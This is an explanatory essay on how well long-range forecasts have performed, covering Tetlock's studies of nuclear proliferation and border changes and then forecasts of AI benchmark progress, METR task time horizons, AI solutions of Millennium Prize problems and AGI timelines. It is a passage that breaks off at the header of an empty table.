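Four of the 1988 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. In the 1997 group, eleven people had written about proliferation and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists, so the study's non-experts were not ordinary members of the public.

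India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. In the 25 years from 1997, borders or control of territory changed in nine of the 40 cases, including Sudan, Kosovo and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One answers 0% to everything, meaning no change, and the other gives the base rate for that subject and horizon, calculated afterwards. These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

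| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

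At 25 years, the proliferation experts' score was half that of the base rate (lower is better). The non-experts improved on the base rate by about a fifth, and both groups improved on it by about an eighth on questions about borders. These forecasters beat a baseline that had the benefit of hindsight, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can show skill a decade or more ahead. We can learn little from the five-year proliferation scores, because the answer was yes for only one of the 42 questions.

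Raw scores were worse for longer-range forecasts on both subjects, partly because distant outcomes are more uncertain. The skill score allows for this. It fell from about 67% at 10 years to 50% at 25 years for the proliferation experts, and from about 36% to 12% for forecasts about borders. These percentages are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, also reports the AUC, the measure of discrimination on which guessing scores 0.5. Between forecasts 5 years ahead and forecasts 25 years ahead, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for the proliferation experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the non-experts. On borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, still well above guessing.

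The percentage of correct forecasts makes the results look better than they were, because most of the events in question did not happen. The political scientist Paul Poast was encouraged that forecasters were on the right side of 50% about nine times in ten. Experts were right about 96% of the time on proliferation and 90% on borders, but someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 92% and 85% of the time. Finley's tornado forecasts had looked good for the same reason. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast discusses why experts led on only one subject.

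### Why expertise helped on only one subject

The proliferation experts and non-experts were about equally well calibrated across the three horizons. What set the experts apart was discrimination, on which they scored 0.046 against the non-experts' 0.023 (higher is better). The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where this came from:

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Tested a weapon? |
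|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The experts gave each of the three countries that went on to test a weapon a probability about 20 percentage points higher than non-experts did, and gave most of the other countries a lower one. Iran was their main mistake. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance at any of the three horizons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

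Poast thinks the difference arose because proliferation is technical. People who follow it only in the news miss important details and overestimate how easily a country can build a bomb, but a well-informed outsider can understand a border dispute nearly as well as a specialist.

Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggests that the non-experts reasoned from a theory then popular in the study of world politics. The theory holds that countries cannot rely on others to protect them, so those with dangerous neighbours and the means to build a bomb will eventually build one. It leaves out the domestic politics, alliances, sanctions and threats of force that hold many countries back. In 1963, President Kennedy imagined 25 or more nuclear powers, but by 2023 there were nine. The forecasts fit Solingen's explanation fairly well, since non-experts gave higher chances to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan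 and Saudi Arabia, although not to Germany or Iran.

One participant's reasoning from 1997 shows what the experts knew. The participant wrote that many countries could build a bomb, but strong forces discouraged most of them. In South Asia and North Korea, however, nationalism would outweigh sanctions. The participant thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. The Middle East was the most uncertain case, but the participant expected Israel and the United States to keep watch and make it hard to build a weapon there. India and Pakistan held their tests the following year, and North Korea held its first test nine years after the forecast.

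Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a short checklist might reproduce most of this judgment. It would cover whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is at risk, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could persuade it to stop. There is no comparable checklist for border changes, because their causes vary too much. A specialist on Sudan doesn't necessarily know more about Kashmir or Quebec than a generalist does.

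A third commentator, Daniel Treisman, argues more generally that expertise helps most when a process is neither so regular that everyone can predict it nor so irregular that no one can, because specialists can notice patterns that others miss. This is plausible, but it explains two results after the fact. To test it, someone would have to say beforehand which subjects fall in this middle range.

### Averaging, and a curve to 100 years

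Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, and improved it most at 25 years. The reason is partly arithmetic. If several people give probabilities $f_i$ for an event, their average is $\bar f$, and $x$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

$$\text{mean of }(f_i-x)^2=(\bar f-x)^2+\text{mean of }(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is a typical individual's Brier score. The first term on the right is the score of the average forecast, and the last measures how much people disagree. The average forecast therefore scores better than the typical individual by exactly the amount of disagreement. For North Korea, the experts' 25-year forecasts averaged 72%, with a typical spread of 25 points. A typical expert scored about 0.14, while the average forecast scored about 0.08. Averaging helped most at 25 years, which means people disagreed most at that distance.

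The average forecast of a large enough group beat the base rate on both subjects at all three horizons, which averaging alone doesn't guarantee. It also beat most of the group's individual members. On borders, groups of non-experts did slightly better than groups of experts.

Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method of combining forecasts, which starts from the base rate and measures how far each person departs from it. If people depart from it because they know different things, a good combination should depart further than their simple average. This method worked best at 5 and 10 years, while simple averaging was slightly better at 25, perhaps because people had different, useful information about the nearer future but mostly differed at random about the more distant one. The elaborate method also had an unfair advantage, because it used base rates that nobody knew until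 afterwards.

To look beyond 25 years, the authors fitted a curve to the Brier scores. With $t$ as the horizon in years,

$$B(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the horizon at which the score would reach 0.5 and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. On this curve, border forecasts reach 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, soon after 50 years. Proliferation forecasts stay below 0.25 even at 100 years, and the experts stay further below it than the non-experts.

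The curve is weak evidence for a 50-year limit. It rises towards 1 for any forecaster whose scores get worse with distance, so it must cross 0.25 at some point, and the data affect only when it does. It is also based on only three horizons. And 0.25 is a poor benchmark. If borders kept changing at the same rate, about 40% of the cases would change within 50 years, and someone who knew that rate would still score 0.24. The projection therefore mostly reflects that the outcomes themselves become very uncertain, and only slightly reflects bad forecasting.

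### What skeptics can say against the study

Tetlock and colleagues agree that their questions favoured the forecasters, and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, which nobody could confirm until the outcomes were known. Few people would expect similar results on questions such as who will be US president in 25 years. The study can show that skill is possible on some subjects, but not how common those subjects are.

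The proliferation questions may have been easy. Anyone who read a good newspaper could dismiss Sweden or Brazil, and easy questions improve everyone's average score. The experts still did better when only India, Pakistan and North Korea were counted as hard cases, but that test is too favorable to them. Every country in that set went nuclear, so whoever gave the highest probabilities would get the best score.

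A better test adds Iran and Iraq, which both groups also saw as serious risks. The published averages and spreads imply that the experts' 25-year forecasts for these five countries scored about 0.19 and the non-experts' about 0.28. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the experts showed some skill on the hard cases, while the non-experts did worse than this baseline. The experts' lead also held up in the paper's own analysis, which added Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya to the hard cases.

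The small sample is a more serious problem. The main comparison of experts with non-experts uses 126 pairs of scores, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than one time in a thousand. But the pairs are much weaker evidence than 126 independent results would be, because they come from asking about much the same countries at three horizons in two different years. Only ten of the pairs are for events that happened. All ten come from three countries, and experts who were right about Pakistan got credit for it five times.

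The same problem affects a calculation in the authors' later reply. According to that calculation, a government acting whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the proliferation that occurred, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only country to test a weapon within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of eleven experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance in 1997.

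Tetlock and colleagues accept that the experts' lead may be a fluke. Across enough subjects, experts will sometimes beat non-experts by luck, and here they won on one of two. The team had not expected to find skill at 25 years, so it asked questions that far ahead only sporadically.

The paper also rescores the forecasts with some outcomes changed, to test how much the result depends on luck. If Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given this a higher chance than the non-experts had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built bombs too, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the experts' lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02. On borders, the experts would still have done neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the non-experts if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

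The later reply also concedes that the experts' lead would have vanished quickly if a nuclear Iran had set off a chain reaction across the Arab world and beyond. If every question had been as hard as Iran, expertise would have given almost no advantage. The reply also grants skeptics that 1997 to 2022 was a fairly calm period, so experts whose knowledge suits such times might do badly in turbulent ones.

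Poast objects to the whole exercise, arguing that a good theory identifies the conditions under which an event will happen, not whether it will happen. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the violence of the years before 1945, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central Europe stayed at peace. Poast concludes that Mearsheimer's forecast looks quite accurate. But because NATO didn't dissolve, the forecast was never tested, and events neither support nor refute it.

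Tetlock and colleagues agree that conditional forecasts would help governments more than unconditional ones. A president would learn little from being told that Iran has a 30% chance of getting a nuclear weapon, and much more from knowing how sanctions or an ultimatum would change that chance. But governments follow only one policy at a time, so researchers can score only the forecasts for the policy chosen. With 25-year horizons, this would further reduce the already small number of results.

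The paper proposes settling the argument with a new set of forecasts for 2024 to 2049, using a finer probability scale and letting each camp pick hard but fair questions for the other. It also assigns numbers to each camp's prediction of the experts' lead, measured in units of how much the lead varies between questions. Skeptics predict a lead of zero, give or take 0.1, and meliorists predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. The lead on proliferation was 0.4, which would be an extreme surprise for skeptics and a moderate one for meliorists, although the lead on borders was about zero.

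### Nuclear war over 50 and 100 years

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 50-year and 100-year periods end in 2047 and 2097. The table gives the average forecasts of the eleven proliferation experts and the 23 others, and the constant yearly risk that would produce each average.

| Horizon | Experts | Implied yearly risk | Non-experts | Implied yearly risk |
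|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts gave lower probabilities of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years than the non-experts did, and no nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. This is very weak evidence of skill, because when there is only one event and it doesn't happen, whoever gives the lowest probability gets the best score. Someone who answered 0% without thinking would have beaten them all. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score over the two horizons of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73.

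At 50 and 100 years, the two groups almost agreed. Tetlock and colleagues had hoped to put more trust in the long-range forecasts of people with better short-range records, but doing so here would hardly change the estimate. The agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because the experts' averages imply a roughly steady yearly risk, while the non-experts' imply one that falls by more than half as the horizon grows. The non-experts may have thought the danger would fade, or they may have started with a high figure for ten years and not raised it enough for a century. Tetlock and colleagues found this second habit in the forecasts about countries too, and least among the proliferation experts.

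Opinions varied far more within each group than between groups. The experts' forecasts of the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years averaged 40%, with a typical spread of 32 percentage points. Views on nuclear deterrence explained much of the disagreement. People who thought deterrence could easily fail gave much higher chances of nuclear war, and the correlation between the two was 0.77 for the 100-year forecasts.

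## How well has AI progress been forecast one to three years ahead?

It will be decades before anyone can score the nuclear forecasts for 2047 and 2097. Forecasts of AI progress can be tested sooner, because AI can advance a lot in one to three years.

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, were given 172 questions. Some were about the chance of human extinction by 2100, and others were about events only a few years away. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had settled.

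AI progressed faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
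| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on general progress in language models, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four separate ones. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500.

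The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

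In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more, but specialists' usual enthusiasm for their own subject would have produced the same result.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did no better than a baseline that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but it didn't beat the trend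 baseline.

The baselines did well partly because many questions were about quantities that changed slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The AI scores fit neither description, so the baselines' success doesn't show whether a trend line would have predicted them.

An earlier contest had a similar result. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the scores on benchmarks such as MATH were at the far upper end of what the forecasters thought possible. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions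 were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress", but the forecasts for 2025 fit that conclusion less well.

### Forecasts for 2025

In December 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 people took part. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

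| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
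| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A forecast of no change would have been far off on all five benchmarks. Epoch AI doesn't compare the respondents' forecasts with a trend line, which would be a harder test. It suspects that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

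The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because it pooled two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high.

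Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed success with AI's effects on the world. That contrast is partly due to the scale, because benchmark scores can't go above 100% and errors near the top look small. On Cybench, the median respondent expected AI to fail 38% of the tasks, and it failed 18%. The forecast failure rate was about twice the actual rate, which is proportionally about as large an error as the revenue forecast, which was about half the actual figure.

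An outdated starting figure and an underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the revenue error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

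Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third did. Between 86% and 87% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. The share was 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions is about 77%, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But with only seven outcomes, one more result as unexpected as revenue would have lowered the average noticeably.

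AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, but three related questions are too few to prove much. Many people correctly doubted that models could invent new weapons threats but did not expect them to help novices as much as they did. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

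The respondents were not typical of forecasters or of AI experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet as a group they still underestimated revenue. They predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the 2022 tournament's participants, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shorter horizon and how much from learning or from who chose to take part.

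### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited answers until 25 January. The survey's questions run to the end of the year, so nobody can fully score it yet. Some other forecasts for 2026 can already be judged.

Several of these use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's task time horizon, which is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

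On 14 January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the best published figure would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast "much too conservative".

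Cotra's original forecast may turn out to have been quite good. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, well inside her range of 15 to 40. The comparison is imperfect because METR had by then added longer and harder tasks. The March estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

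AI progress overtook the forecasts of one expert panel more quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from a survey that opened on 20 April, including some for a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was then 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5.

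On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected by December had happened within three weeks.

Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In January, Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about roughly four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By September, AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

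### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven math problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers.

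The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of those with high forecasts pointed to AI's recent results at the Mathematical Olympiad, or to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts often replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

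On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the agents proved that a smoothly driven fluid obeying these equations can develop a point where it flows infinitely fast. They took 88 hours and built on a method that two mathematicians had developed over several years. The date Hassabis had forecast was about two months too early, and he was wrong about which company would solve the problem.

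The second proof came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind that language and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

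But the forecasting question hasn't resolved. It follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require that the solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not accept a computer's check alone, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

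No proof released in late 2026 can meet the two-year rule by the end of 2027. The 2027 question will therefore resolve as "no" unless the institute accepts some earlier work in time, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2030 question is still open. The institute awarded its only prize so far more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay would put an award in about 2033.

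Other details could matter too. LEAP counts AI's help as "substantial" only if a panel of five mathematicians would agree that it was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Navier-Stokes proof relies on a term that is in the Clay Institute's statement of the problem but that most experts leave out. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* says some mathematicians may therefore call the solution a loophole.

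In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count for this question, because Alpöge guided the work.

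The proofs came much sooner than the median expert expected, if we ignore the rules and count the proofs themselves as the outcome. To satisfy the two-year rule by 2030, a proof had to be published by the end of 2028. A 20% chance of such a proof, spread evenly over the time available, gives about a 6% chance in the first year. For an expert who ignored the rule and spread the 20% over the whole period to 2030, the first-year chance would have been about 4%.

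One such outcome can't refute the median forecast, but it is evidence in favour of the experts who gave higher probabilities. Those who gave a 50% chance of success by 2030 had assigned it five times the probability of those who gave 10%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the first by about five to one. The second proof adds less evidence than the first, since the same advance in AI probably led to both.

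The proofs are also poor evidence about LEAP's forecasts on other subjects. Mathematics suits current AI because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration on benchmarks was concentrated in mathematics and programming. METR found weaker results where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of them useful. We therefore can't infer from the proofs whether the panel was also too cautious about new drugs, which have to pass years of clinical trials.

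### Why a year is a long time

METR's estimates keep overtaking forecasts partly because small differences in a growth rate soon become large differences in the result. If the time horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{\,t/d}$$

METR used to estimate a doubling every seven months, which makes the time horizon 3.3 times as long after a year. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times as long. Starting from 27 hours:

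| Time from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 270 hours | 89 hours | 3 |
| 2 years | 2,700 hours | 290 hours | 9 |
| 3 years | 28,000 hours | 950 hours | 29 |

A working year is roughly 2,000 hours. After three years, one forecaster would expect AI to complete tasks that take a skilled person 14 working years, and the other would expect tasks that take less than six months. Even a small error in the growth rate can double a three-year forecast. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and the true one is four months, the forecast is 1,024-fold growth and the actual growth is 512-fold.

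Nobody knows how long the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, calculated growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase one kind of training faster than their total computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate of a time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

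An accurate forecast of METR's measure can still be a poor forecast of what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

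### Asking for a date or a level

Forecasters who disagree enormously about how capable AI will be in three years may disagree much less about when it will reach a given level. The time needed to get from $H_0$ to a level $L$ is

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{L}{H_0}$$

Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 2.6 doublings. That is about nine months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 18 months if each takes seven. Counting from November 2026, the two forecasters would predict September 2027 and June 2028. These dates are nine months apart, whereas the same beliefs about doubling time led to three-year predictions that differed 29-fold.

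Errors in measuring today's level also matter less for forecasts of dates than for forecasts of levels. If the true time horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, every level forecast from the trend will be 2.3 times too high. But each level will be reached only 1.2 doublings later than forecast, or about four months at the faster rate.

The two forecasters still disagree when their forecasts are expressed as dates. One always expects to wait about twice as long as the other, so the gap in months grows as the level gets further away. For tasks of 2,000 hours, the two waits are about 22 and 43 months. Forecasts of dates can also be badly wrong. The worst error on the 2022 tournament's AI questions was about the year in which AI would win an Olympiad gold medal.

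Forecasting dates also loses its advantage when growth is slow or flattening, because the error in a date is roughly the error in the level divided by the speed of change. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven percentage points too high. If scores had stopped rising at 81%, a forecast of when they would reach 88% could have been wrong by years, or they might never have reached it. A date question should therefore let forecasters give a probability that the event never happens.

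Growth rates matter outside software too. In the last quarter of 2024, self-driving cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. For 2027, Mayland forecast 2.2% and LEAP's median expert forecast 7.3%. Mayland's forecast implies that the share doubles every year for three years, and the experts' implies that it triples every year. Mayland expected regulation and the work of expanding from city to city to slow growth.

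Asking forecasters both what level a measure will reach by a given date and when it will reach a given level can reveal assumptions that neither answer shows alone. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling only about every three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a doubling about every 20 months. Some forecasters may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but anyone who had seen both answers side by side would have had to justify it or change an answer.

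## How much can forecasts of when AGI will arrive be relied on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive have no shared test, unlike LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks, which will be settled when METR publishes a number. Each group of forecasters uses its own test for AGI, so some of the disagreement about dates arises because they are predicting different things.

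### How forecasters arrive at a date

The oldest method of forecasting when AGI will arrive is to ask experts. A survey led by Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when labour would be fully automated.

LEAP asked its panel about an AI system that is on sale and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

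The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2058, eight years after their median date. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people's answers.

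Forecasting platforms collect predicted dates from anyone, and people can change their answers at any time. Metaculus asks when a single "general AI" system will meet a list of requirements, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces. The system must pass a hard Turing test, in which judges can't tell it from a person in conversation. It must also reach set scores on academic and programming tests and assemble a model Ferrari. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car wouldn't meet the requirements.

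Other forecasts are based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model forecast when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It estimated the amount needed partly by comparison with the human brain, and gave a 46% chance that this much would be affordable by 2050. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept the amount the same but replaced some of the other inputs with superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament. This lowered the chance to about 20%.

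The last method extrapolates METR's task time horizons to the level that a milestone is assumed to require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to forecast when AI will reach "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the required time horizon, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one.

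The formula for the time needed to reach a level shows how much this matters. Starting from the 1.5 hours that models could manage in April 2026, and counting 2,000 hours to a working year:

$$5.5\times\log_2\frac{6{,}000}{1.5}\approx 66\text{ months}\qquad\qquad 4\times\log_2\frac{2{,}000}{1.5}\approx 42\text{ months}$$

The first calculation gives late 2031 and the second gives autumn 2029. The group's own dates are earlier because, in its model, doublings speed up as AI helps with AI research. Nobody knows how much they will speed up, or what time horizon would be enough to replace a software team.

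The table shows the estimates from each method. "Latest" means the latest available for that definition, so some are several years old.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Earlier estimates | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
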